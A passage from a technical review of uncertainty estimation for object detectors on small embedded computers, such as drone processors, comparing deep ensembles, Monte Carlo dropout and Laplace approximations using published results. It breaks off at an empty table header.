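The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, but they have the same architecture and learn from the same images and labels, so they share any gaps and misleading patterns in the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. A good decoy tank could produce the same confident agreement, because every member has learned to classify objects that look like tanks as tanks.

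A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Let a member's error be the gap between the probability it gives to a class and the correct value. Suppose the errors average zero over many images and have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. Squaring the sum of $N$ errors gives $N$ terms that pair a member with itself, each worth $\sigma^2$ on average, and $N(N-1)$ terms that pair different members, each worth $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the averaged prediction's error:

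$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.90σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.36σ² | 0.84σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.28σ² | 0.82σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |

Extra members shrink only the second term. At a correlation of 0.8, five members reduce the variance to 0.84σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.8σ².

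The same algebra shows that the members' disagreement, measured as their average squared distance from their mean, is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(1-1/N)$. This equals the error variance that averaging removes, which is 0.16σ² in the example. The other 0.84σ² remains in the averaged prediction, and most of it is error that the members share, which does not affect their disagreement.

The factor $1-1/N$ is also a useful guide to ensemble size on small computers. Whatever the correlation, two members give half the reduction in squared error that an unlimited ensemble would, five give 80% and ten give 90%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet results for one to ten members fit this pattern closely. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, fell from $0.317 \times 10^{-3}$ for one network to $0.294 \times 10^{-3}$ for two, $0.280 \times 10^{-3}$ for five and $0.275 \times 10^{-3}$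 for ten. Extrapolating with the formula gives about $0.270 \times 10^{-3}$ for an unlimited ensemble. The share of wrong labels fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

So a drone with time to run only two members would still get half of the available improvement in its probabilities. But its warning signal would be very noisy for any single image, because it would estimate disagreement from only two members.

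### The dispute over whether an ensemble is Bayesian

A deep ensemble averages the predictions from a handful of weight settings, counting each equally. Researchers have disagreed since the method appeared about whether this approximates the Bayesian average, which includes every possible setting and counts each in proportion to its plausibility.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian and saw that as an advantage. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate networks is correct, and it puts nearly all the weight on the best one as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining several networks, which may work better when none of the candidates is correct.

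Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that an ensemble does approximate the Bayesian average. As Gillis and Trappenberg summarise their view, the posterior has many separate peaks, which correspond to valleys in the loss, and an ensemble works because it averages over several of them. Many formally Bayesian methods explore only one peak, so they may approximate the full average less well. In the same year, Pearce and colleagues showed that there is a stronger case for treating a modified ensemble as approximately Bayesian. They pulled each member towards its own random draw from the prior, the distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive.

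Critics object to reading ordinary ensemble members as samples from the posterior. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) analyses an idealised case, similar to ordinary ensemble training, in which every member fits the same fixed training set exactly. In that case, the members disagree on a new input only because they started from different random weights, and the size of the disagreement depends on how widely the engineer scattered those weights. Doubling the scatter would double the spread of the predictions without changing what the data support. Real networks are more complicated, but the result makes it hard to treat the raw amount of disagreement as a measure of missing knowledge.

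The dispute over whether deep ensembles are Bayesian affects how people interpret their uncertainty estimates. If the members were fair samples from the posterior, a mutual information of 0.3 bit would have a definite meaning and could be compared between systems. Otherwise, it is only a score that needs testing. None of the arguments for the Bayesian view shows that five ordinary members disagree by the right amount, so a supplier's claim that its ensemble is "Bayesian" does not replace test results.

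### Could one larger network do the same?

A more practical objection is that a single larger network might make better use of the computing an ensemble requires. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common image classifier, with one wider network of similar design. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set with the same classes. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their image-by-image gains of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new set.

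They also tested whether ensembles are especially robust to shifted images. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on shifted images quite well. Ensembles followed the same trend, so an ensemble lost about as much accuracy under shift as a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images.

Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but each member was also less confident on the shifted images. When they compared familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty across individual members, the amount of disagreement was almost identical. This suggests that measuring disagreement adds little information about shift beyond the members' own confidence.

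*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyzes a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. It proves that if each member has more adjustable weights than there are training examples, an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network, and a finite ensemble comes close to a single model with the same total number of weights. Disagreement among members then measures how much a member's predictions would change if it were made much wider, which need not depend on how unfamiliar the input is.

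The case against ensembles has two gaps. One is the amount of computation the larger single network needs. Dern and colleagues describe the larger network in this kind of comparison as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. A layer's weights grow with its input width times its output width, so widening every layer fourfold gives about sixteen times the weights of one ResNet-18, or four times those of the whole four-member ensemble. A single network that matches an ensemble but is four times its size would be a poor choice for a drone. Abe and colleagues themselves say that the choice may depend on the computing budget, and that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

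The other gap is that all their shifted test sets contained the same classes as the training data. They show what happens when a known vehicle appears in fog or through a different camera, but not when the object belongs to no known class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did test unknown classes, and their ensembles became less confident on those classes as members were added, but they did not compare the ensembles with a larger single network.

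Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reply to the objection with experiments on language models, comparing ensembles with a single larger model that has the same total number of weights or uses the same training compute. Most of the ensembles did worse than the single model. But the gap narrowed as the models grew, and some ensembles did better than the single model on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas. The researchers predict that, beyond a certain size, dividing a fixed number of weights or amount of compute among several models will work better than using it all for one.

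That is of little help to embedded systems, which use small networks. If image classifiers follow the same pattern, which nobody has established, a designer who cares only about accuracy should usually spend the available computing time on one larger network. The argument for an ensemble then depends on whether disagreement among its members catches unknown objects that the larger network would confidently mislabel.

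### Larger members disagree less

Disagreement also shrinks as the members get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained sets of ten simple networks on handwritten digits, making the networks wider from one set to the next. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell, even on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble because its layers average over many internal units. Ten wide networks would then give similar answers to one another, as large ensembles do. To test this, he searched one very wide network for ten different subsets of its weights that could each classify digits. Together, the subsets recovered most of the disagreement found among the members of a normally trained ensemble. He notes that this result is consistent with his explanation but doesn't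 prove it.

Less disagreement does not necessarily mean worse detection. In the same experiment, the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly with width, because mutual information fell for both kinds of image and their ranking was preserved. But Kirsch also reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found detection got much worse with size for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

In the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, disagreement among ensemble members falls gradually as the models grow. Across model families, a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by roughly 17% to 37%. The error that the members share falls faster, so the remaining disagreement reflects a growing fraction of the total error.

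In a fielded system, a warning threshold is therefore valid only for the set of networks it was chosen for. If an operator replaces a small detector with a larger one and keeps the old threshold, the system will probably issue fewer warnings about unknown objects, whether or not it has become better at recognising them.

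## Does Monte Carlo dropout give the same information for less?

A deep ensemble of five networks needs five training runs and five sets of stored weights. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs only one of each, because it creates its ensemble members by switching off a different random part of a single network on each forward pass. Every pass still takes time to run.

### From training trick to uncertainty estimate

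Engineers first used dropout to stop networks from memorising their training images. Each time the network processes a training image, the software draws a new random mask that sets some units' outputs to zero, for example 10% of them. It usually scales up the remaining outputs to keep the average signal the same, then adjusts the weights as normal. Since any unit may be missing, the network can't depend on a few units always working together. After training, ordinary dropout does nothing, so all the units are active and the network produces one answer in a single pass.

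Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving the masks on in use:

1. Train a network with dropout.
2. Run each new image through it $T$ times, with a new random mask each time.
3. Average the $T$ sets of class probabilities to get the prediction.
4. Measure how much the $T$ outputs differ, for example by their mutual information.

Gal and Ghahramani tried Monte Carlo dropout on a network trained to read handwritten digits, using 12 pictures of a 1 rotated by increasing angles. The network labelled the first five pictures 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the pictures it labelled 5, a single pass could give a very high softmax value, but the values varied enormously over 100 passes. In another experiment, they used 1,000 passes to draw smooth graphs, but found that about ten gave a reasonable estimate.

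### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani approximated the posterior by variational inference. This means choosing a simpler family of distributions and searching it for the one closest to the posterior. Their family consists of networks with random units missing. For layer $i$, with dropout rate $r_i$,

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-r_i\\ 0 & \text{with probability } r_i\end{cases}$$

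Here $M_i$ holds the learned weights. A zero in $z_i$ wipes out one column of the matrix, which contains all the weights leading out of one unit. Each column therefore has only two possible states, its learned values or all zeros. A layer with $K$ inputs has $2^K$ possible versions, all built from the same learned weights. (In the full derivation, each state is a narrow bell curve around those values.)

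The distance between the approximation $q$ and the posterior is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Making it as small as possible is equivalent to minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid W)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\bigr).$$

The expectation is the average training loss over all possible masks. Ordinary dropout training gives an unbiased estimate of it by drawing one random mask per image. The KL term keeps $q$ close to the prior $p(W)$ and is approximately a penalty on large weights, which most engineers already use as weight decay. So anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted this approximation, and each pass with a random mask uses weights sampled from it.

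The argument shows that dropout training searches for the best fit to the true posterior within a family of distributions, but not that any member of that family is close to the posterior. The networks sampled by dropout are all variations on one trained solution, and in Fort and colleagues' tests such variations tended to disagree less than separately trained networks. The proof also assumes dropout before every weight layer, but engineers often add it only near the end, as Gal and Ghahramani did in their digit network.

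### What one set of weights saves

Running $T$ MC dropout passes in sequence takes $T$ times the latency and energy of one pass, the same as running an ensemble of $T$ members. MC dropout therefore helps when memory is scarce, but not when time or energy is. The hypothetical microcontroller described earlier had memory for only three ensemble members but time for ten passes, so MC dropout could use all ten.

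On the Jetson-class module, where time is the limit, MC dropout may be slower than an ensemble, because it typically takes ten or more passes and an ensemble usually has only five members. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) reports timings for both methods with the same detector on a desktop graphics card. MC dropout with ten passes ran at 2.6 frames a second, and an ensemble of five ran at 6.1 or 3.4, depending on how the software merged the boxes.

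Gal and Ghahramani wrote that the passes can run at the same time and so take no longer than a single pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) suggests doing this by copying the image $N$ times and processing the copies as one batch, each with its own mask. But this only helps if the chip has idle capacity, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that small computers may not have any. In the earlier example, where one 12 ms pass keeps the graphics processor 40% busy, ten passes would take 48 ms at best, well over the 33 ms between frames.

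Caching is more promising. Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-YOLO*, added dropout to the detector YOLOv3, but only before the last two layers of each of its three output branches. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass, so the software can compute it once, store it and repeat only the rest. If a share $c$ of a pass's time comes before the first dropout layer, $T$ passes take

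$$c + T(1-c)$$

times as long as one pass. With $c = 0.9$ and $T = 10$ that is 1.9 times, so the 12 ms detector would need about 23 ms and could keep up with the camera.

Azevedo and colleagues timed their detector on a Jetson TX2, an older relative of the Orin modules. Plain YOLOv3 took 162 ms per image. Ten full passes took ten times as long, but caching reduced that to two to three times as long, or roughly 320 to 490 ms. By the formula above, the repeated layers must have taken about 11% to 22% of the time for a full pass. Power draw barely rose from 9 W, so energy per image rose roughly in proportion to time, from 1.5 J to between 3 and 4.5 J.

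The drawback of caching is that the cached layers add no disagreement between passes. If their output omits the features that make a vehicle unfamiliar, all ten passes start from the same incomplete description.

How much the placement of dropout matters seems to depend on the detector. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tried dropout at different depths in three detectors. They discarded detections in order, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the share of the remaining detections that were correct. Late dropout did better than early dropout in YOLOv8x and in RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, but slightly worse in the older Faster R-CNN. The test used ordinary photographs like the training images, so it doesn't show what happens with unfamiliar objects.

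### Adding dropout to a detector

Many object detectors contain no dropout, as Azevedo and colleagues note, so using Monte Carlo dropout requires adding it. They added it to a trained YOLOv3 without further training. Mean average precision fell from 26.1% to 25.5% at a dropout rate of 5%, to 22.7% at 25%, and to 7.5% at 75%. With 50 more rounds of training, the 25% version recovered to 24.2%.

In return, the detector gave much better information about objects' locations, but not about their classes. At the 5% rate, a score for how well the predicted box and its uncertainty cover the object rose from 18.4 to 48.5, close to the 49.2 of a five-network ensemble. Plain YOLOv3 produces no uncertainty estimate for its boxes, which lowers its score. The average probability given to the correct class fell slightly, from 72.9% to 71.9%, and the ensemble didn't improve it either.

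Müller and colleagues put dropout deeper inside their detectors and found them more fragile. With little retraining, the models tolerated a dropout rate of only about 1%. They also tested how uncertainty responded to distribution shift, using bad-weather photographs, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. On tattoos, RT-DETR's mean average precision fell by 69% while its entropy rose only marginally, whereas Faster R-CNN's entropy roughly doubled. Part of that difference may come from how they measured entropy. For RT-DETR they averaged it over every class, and most classes get a probability near zero whatever the object is.

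Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, tested most directly whether the extra signal catches errors. They used EfficientDet-D0, a compact detector, with a dropout rate of 5%, because 10% "drastically reduced" its performance. On a desktop graphics card, ten passes took 190 ms an image, compared with 35 ms for the plain detector. The effects differed across three sets of road scenes:

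| Dataset | Average precision, plain | With MC dropout | Calibration error, plain | With MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 72.8 | 70.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| BDD100K | 24.7 | 25.6 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CODA | 16.1 | 17.0 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

They suggest that averaging over random passes helps on the noisy, varied images in BDD100K and CODA but hurts on the cleaner KITTI images. Calibration got worse on all three datasets.

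They then used uncertainty to discard false detections while keeping 95% of the correct ones. The faster alternative to MC dropout was loss attenuation (abbreviated "LA" in the paper, but unrelated to Laplace), which trains the network to output a variance for each box in a single pass. It took 32 ms. Loss attenuation combined with softmax entropy removed 71% of false detections on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 44% on CODA. Adding MC dropout multiplied the computing time by more than five and raised these figures by at most two percentage points, to 72%, 38% and 46%. When an optimiser chose how much weight to give each signal, it gave the dropout passes' disagreement about box position a weight of 0.03 on KITTI and zero on the other two datasets.

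Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Dropout lowered their detector's mean average precision from 28.5% to 27.5% and made its uncertainty estimates worse, while an ensemble raised mean average precision to 29.2%. They concluded that neither method was worth the extra computation. However, they trained on 70,000 frames, which may have left little epistemic uncertainty to detect, and they evaluated only known classes.

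Disagreement should be most useful for objects of unknown classes, but the evidence is mixed. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which thresholding on MC dropout's uncertainty reduced errors on these objects more than thresholding on softmax confidence. However, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that MC dropout consistently had difficulty detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and that its results were unstable when the dropout rate, training length or network size changed.

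### Does the spread measure missing knowledge?

The main theoretical criticism is that an engineer picks the dropout rate by hand, and the rate partly determines how much the passes disagree. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) shows this for a very simple network. Suppose a network estimates range by adding up $K$ equal contributions, and dropout removes each one with probability $r$. If the average output is $\bar y$, the variance across passes is

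$$\bar y^2\,\frac{r}{K(1-r)}.$$

With 100 contributions and an average estimate of 100 metres, the standard deviation is 3.3 metres at a dropout rate of 10% and 10 metres at a rate of 50%. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so the spread stays the same as data accumulate, whereas a real posterior would normally narrow. The spread also doubles for a target twice as far away, whether or not the network has seen more examples at that distance.

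*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a related result for networks of any design. Duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, although a Bayesian posterior that counted the copies as new observations would narrow. The paper calls this result "somewhat contrived", and copied photographs do add no new information. But the proof shows that, at a fixed dropout rate, the dropout distribution does not reflect how much evidence the network was trained on.

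Larger networks can partly compensate for the choice of dropout rate during training. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with dropout rates of 10% and 20% on a small set of carbon dioxide measurements. The spread of predictions differed between the two rates early in training but was almost the same by the end. The choice of rate still matters a great deal in image recognition. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 10% worked best on the small CIFAR-10 photographs but badly on ImageNet, where the researchers had to use 5%.

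Gal and two colleagues responded with *Concrete Dropout* (2017), a method that learns the dropout rates along with the weights. Training can then lower a rate as data accumulate, and they reported better calibration and less trial and error. This answers the complaint about hand-picked rates, but the family of distributions stays narrow. Concrete dropout learns one rate per layer rather than a distribution for each weight, as *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. The learned rates also stay the same for every image, including unfamiliar ones. *Rate-In* (2024) tries to fix that by adjusting the rates while the network is in use.

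### Keeping dropout on the chip

Ordinary dropout does nothing after training, so the software that prepares a network for a small computer often deletes it. An engineer who wants MC dropout has to prevent this or build the masks another way. Detection software can also discard class probabilities that the method needs, and Müller and colleagues had to modify two common packages to keep the full set for each box.

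The chip also needs random numbers. Masking 100,000 values on each of ten passes, 30 times a second, takes 30 million random decisions a second. A Jetson's graphics processor can generate these without much trouble, but on an FPGA the generator takes up circuits, and on a microcontroller it takes time. Klein has experimented with optical hardware that gets its randomness from physical noise in light. Engineers can instead draw the masks in advance and store them. Ten masks of 100,000 bits occupy 125 kB, an eighth of the space on a microcontroller with 1 MB free. With stored masks, the same image also always gets the same uncertainty figure.

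If the conversion software deletes the dropout layers and nobody notices, the system still runs and reports an uncertainty figure. But all ten passes give the same output, so their disagreement is zero for every image, including images of objects the network has never seen.

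## Can a formula replace repeated passes? Laplace approximations and Gaussian propagation

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles need several passes for every image. If the plausible weights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), a formula can estimate uncertainty in a similar way in one pass, because a mean and a covariance describe a Gaussian completely. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to a network's weights after ordinary training. Gaussian propagation replaces every number inside the network with a mean and a variance.

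### Fitting a bell curve to a trained network

The Laplace approximation dates from the 18th century, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, argue that it deserves wider use, since an engineer can add it to a finished network without retraining:

1. Train one network as usual, with weight decay. In Bayesian terms, the training loss $L(w)$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior, apart from a constant, so the trained weights $\hat w$ sit at a peak of the posterior.
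2. Measure how sharply the loss rises around $\hat w$ in every direction. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian and written $C$ here, records this curvature.
3. Treat the posterior as a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $C^{-1}$.

The inverse appears because the loss has no slope at the bottom of a valley, so its leading change is quadratic:

$$L(w) \approx L(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top C\,(w-\hat w)$$

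The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, so approximating $L$ with a quadratic makes the posterior Gaussian. A weight with curvature 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, because even a small change makes the network fit the training images noticeably worse. A weight with curvature 1 has a standard deviation of 1. The training images constrain it only weakly, but its value may still matter for an unfamiliar image.

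The Gaussian covers only one valley of the loss, whereas the members of a deep ensemble usually end up in different valleys. Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue from their experiments that covering only one valley may limit the method less than one might expect.

If the loss curves downwards in some directions, the exact Hessian does not give a valid Gaussian. Most software therefore substitutes the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which needs only first derivatives of the network and never has negative curvature. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) shows that this substitution amounts to treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near $\hat w$, and argues that predictions should then come from the same linear model. Running the original network with weights sampled from the Gaussian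 often gives predictions that fit even the training data poorly, and switching to the linear model largely fixed this.

### Shrinking the covariance

A network with 10 million weights has a covariance matrix with $10^{14}$ entries, or 400 terabytes at 4 bytes each, so every practical version of the Laplace approximation leaves out most of the entries.

A diagonal approximation keeps one variance per weight and ignores all correlations between weights. A Kronecker-factored approximation ignores only the correlations between layers. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the full curvature matrix has $(nm)^2$ entries. The Kronecker-factored approximation replaces it with two smaller matrices, an $n \times n$ matrix that describes how the layer's inputs vary together and an $m \times m$ matrix that describes how the loss responds to its outputs. A last-layer approximation treats only the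 final layer's weights as uncertain and can use a full, factored or diagonal covariance for them.

Suppose the last layer turns 512 features into scores for 10 classes, which takes 5,120 weights.

| Covariance of the last layer | Entries | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,120² ≈ 26 million | 105 MB |
| Kronecker-factored | 512² + 10² ≈ 262,000 | 1 MB |
| Diagonal | 5,120 | 20 kB |

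A Jetson with 8 GB can store any of these, although reading 105 MB at 102 GB/s would take about 1 ms per frame. The microcontroller in the earlier example had 1 MB free for weights, so even the factored matrices would not fit beside the network. But a network that small would probably have fewer features, and with 64 features the factored matrices need about 17 kB.

The simplifications reduce the method's ability to detect unfamiliar images. Daxberger and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of clothing, applied the approximation to all its layers and tested it on digits, letters and Japanese characters. The average AUROC was 0.832 with the diagonal version, 0.836 with the factored version and 0.876 with the full matrix. The factored version therefore kept little of the full matrix's advantage on this test, though the full matrix took twice as long to make predictions. They recommend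 the factored version as a good compromise and advise against the diagonal one, which did significantly worse in their wider comparison.

For a network that is already trained, they recommend treating only the last layer as uncertain, which usually worked better than treating all the layers as uncertain and used much less computing resources. Gillis and Trappenberg also regard last-layer versions as the most practical.

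Newer methods include the whole network in other ways. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) keeps only the directions in which the loss curves most. Each direction takes one number per weight, so 20 directions for a network with 10 million weights would take 800 MB. These directions matter most for the training images, so the method may discard directions that would change the output only for an unfamiliar image.

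Engineers don't have to write any of this themselves. Daxberger and colleagues released a library for PyTorch, a common neural network framework, and *laplax* (2025) provides one for JAX, another framework.

### Correcting the confidence in one pass

The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features $\phi$. If the weights are Gaussian, the score is Gaussian too. Its mean $\mu$ is the ordinary score, and its variance is $s^2 = \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of that class's weights.

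With two classes, a network needs only one score, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. Averaging that probability over a Gaussian score has no exact formula, but a close approximation exists:

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if its variance is ignored. If the variance is 10, dividing by the square root, 2.22, shrinks the score to 1.35 and lowers the probability to 0.79. With two classes, the correction never changes the label because it cannot move a score across zero. With more classes, the usual extension divides each score by its own square root before the softmax, so a close decision could change.

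With 512 features, finding $s^2$ takes about 262,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the billions of operations in the forward pass. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports prediction times for its CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network took 1.2 seconds and the last-layer approximation took 1.7 seconds. Versions covering all layers, which drew 20 random sets of weights, took 100 seconds with a diagonal covariance and 151 seconds with a factored one.

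These tests used classifiers that label a whole image. A detector applies its last layer at thousands of positions in each frame, so a designer would probably want to compute the variance only for the boxes the detector is about to report.

The corrected probability combines ambiguity and missing knowledge in one number, so a score of 1.35 with no variance also gives 0.79. To separate ambiguity from missing knowledge, the software can draw random scores from the Gaussian, apply softmax to each draw and compute the mutual information. This repeats only the final step, and Daxberger and colleagues found that drawing scores took about 20% longer than using the formula.

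The approximation also adds little work on the ground. Kristiadi and colleagues fitted the last-layer version for CIFAR-10 in 23 seconds. However, the covariance is specific to one set of weights, so if an operator retrains the detector and sends new weights to a drone, the update has to include a new covariance.

### Confidence far from the training data

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that Gaussian weights stop a two-class ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data, even if only the last layer has them. Far from the data, the score grows roughly in proportion to distance, but so does its standard deviation. Continuing the example:

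| Relative distance | Score | Variance | Ordinary confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.953 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 6 | 40 | 0.998 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.82 |

The corrected confidence levels off at 0.82. In general, the last-layer theorem says that the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \hat w \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

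where $\lVert \hat w \rVert$ is the length of the last layer's weight vector and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction. This guarantees a ceiling below one, but the ceiling may still be high. An operator might well act on 0.82.

The proof covers only two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by 2,000 to push them far from the data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the last-layer version raised the AUROC from 0.109 to 1.000. For one trained on handwritten digits, it reached only 0.096, so the network was nearly always more confident about the noise than about real digits. The factored version covering all layers reached 0.973 on the same test.

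The gains were small on ordinary images, which are what real unfamiliar objects produce. When the CIFAR-10 network was tested on photographs of house numbers, the last-layer version raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964. Temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same constant, reached 0.961. Average confidence on the house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but confidence on familiar images also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%, and the ranking of the images hardly changed.

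Daxberger and colleagues got a similar result with a different network and three sets of unfamiliar photographs. The average AUROC was 0.921 for a single network, 0.922 with their default Laplace approximation and 0.940 for an ensemble of five.

The fixed features are probably the reason. The variance $s^2$ is small when an image excites the features in combinations that were common in training, and large when the combination is unusual. If a tracked excavator excites the same 512 features as a tank, it gets the same score and variance, so the formula gives it the same confidence. Training tunes the earlier layers to separate the known classes, so they may well have discarded whatever distinguishes an excavator from a tank. The cached version of Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness.

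The Laplace approximation has a better record on calibration. Daxberger and colleagues tested it on five datasets with realistic shifts, including satellite images from new regions and years. It was significantly better calibrated than the plain network and about as well calibrated as an ensemble. But temperature scaling was also competitive on the four classification datasets and needs no covariance, so it is a better first choice for someone who only wants better-calibrated confidence figures.

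### Choosing the prior variance

The size of the correction depends partly on the prior variance, which sets how widely the weights can vary under the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues proved for two-class classification that a larger prior variance lowers confidence on every image, including familiar ones, while a prior variance near zero gives nearly the same confidence as the ordinary network. The engineer's choice of prior variance therefore affects the amount of uncertainty, much as the choice of dropout rate does in Monte Carlo dropout.

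Engineers often choose the prior variance that gives the best predictions on held-out images. Kristiadi and colleagues consider this inadequate because those images all resemble the training data, so their selection criterion also favors low confidence on images of random noise. A third option, called marginal likelihood or empirical Bayes, uses only the training data and picks the prior under which those data are most probable, according to the Laplace approximation.

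Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, found a flaw in this last option. Doubling the weights that lead into a ReLU unit and halving those that lead out leaves the network's outputs unchanged for every input. But it changes the length of the weight vector and the curvature, and therefore the prior variance the method selects.

Their simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by $a$, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by $c$. Suppose the only training example has an input of 1 and a noise variance of 1. With $a = 1$ and $c = 1$, their formula gives a prior variance of 2.4, and the output for an input of 1 has a variance of 0.83. With $a = 2$ and $c = ½$, the network computes the same function, but the prior variance becomes 4.5 and the output's variance 0.95. The formula would therefore assign different uncertainties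 to two identical classifiers because training happened to scale their weights differently.

Pal and Rai fix this by rescaling every network to a standard form, with a fixed balance between incoming and outgoing weights, before fitting the Gaussian. Networks that differ only in scaling then get the same uncertainty. Pal and Rai also report better uncertainty estimates than the standard method gives, but their proofs cover only the consistency across scalings.

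### Carrying a mean and a variance through every layer

A variational network learns its Gaussian during training instead of fitting it afterwards. Each weight has a mean and a variance, and training adjusts both to minimise the same kind of objective as Monte Carlo dropout. Storing two numbers per weight doubles the memory. Predictions normally still require many passes, each with newly sampled weights.

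Variational networks are hard to train. For a variational ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Klein and colleagues started from an ordinary trained network and then ran 110 trials to find good settings. They say training on ImageNet would take a prohibitive amount of computation. In Daxberger and colleagues' comparison, a variational network had an AUROC of 0.887 on unfamiliar images, below the 0.921 of a single ordinary network.

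The Probabilistic Forward Pass, which Roth and Pernkopf proposed in 2016 and Klein and colleagues adapted for small processors, removes the repeated passes. It assumes that the intermediate results are Gaussian as well as the weights, so each layer can pass on a mean and a variance. For a weighted sum, with $m$ for means and $v$ for variances,

$$m_{\text{out}} = \sum_j m_{w_j} m_{x_j}, \qquad v_{\text{out}} = \sum_j \left( v_{w_j} m_{x_j}^2 + m_{w_j}^2 v_{x_j} + v_{w_j} v_{x_j} \right).$$

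If a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.1, and its input has mean 3 and variance 0.5, their product adds 6 to the output's mean and 2.95 (0.9 + 2 + 0.05) to its variance.

A ReLU unit needs a further approximation because it sets negative values to zero, so its output is no longer Gaussian. If the input has mean 0 and variance 1, the output is zero half the time and has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The method continues with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance as the output, a step called moment matching. At the end, each class score has a mean and a variance, and the software can draw random scores from these Gaussians to compute mutual information.

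The variance formula also assumes that the inputs to a layer vary independently. In a real network, neighbouring units often respond to the same part of the image, so their outputs are correlated and the calculated variance can be wrong.

### What the single pass costs on a small processor

Klein and colleagues timed the method on small images of digits, processed one at a time on an ARM Cortex-A72, a general-purpose processor core used in the Raspberry Pi 4 hobby computer. The last column below is calculated as 30 times the duration of the ordinary pass.

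| Network | One ordinary pass | Probabilistic Forward Pass | 30 samples, as measured | 30 tuned passes, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
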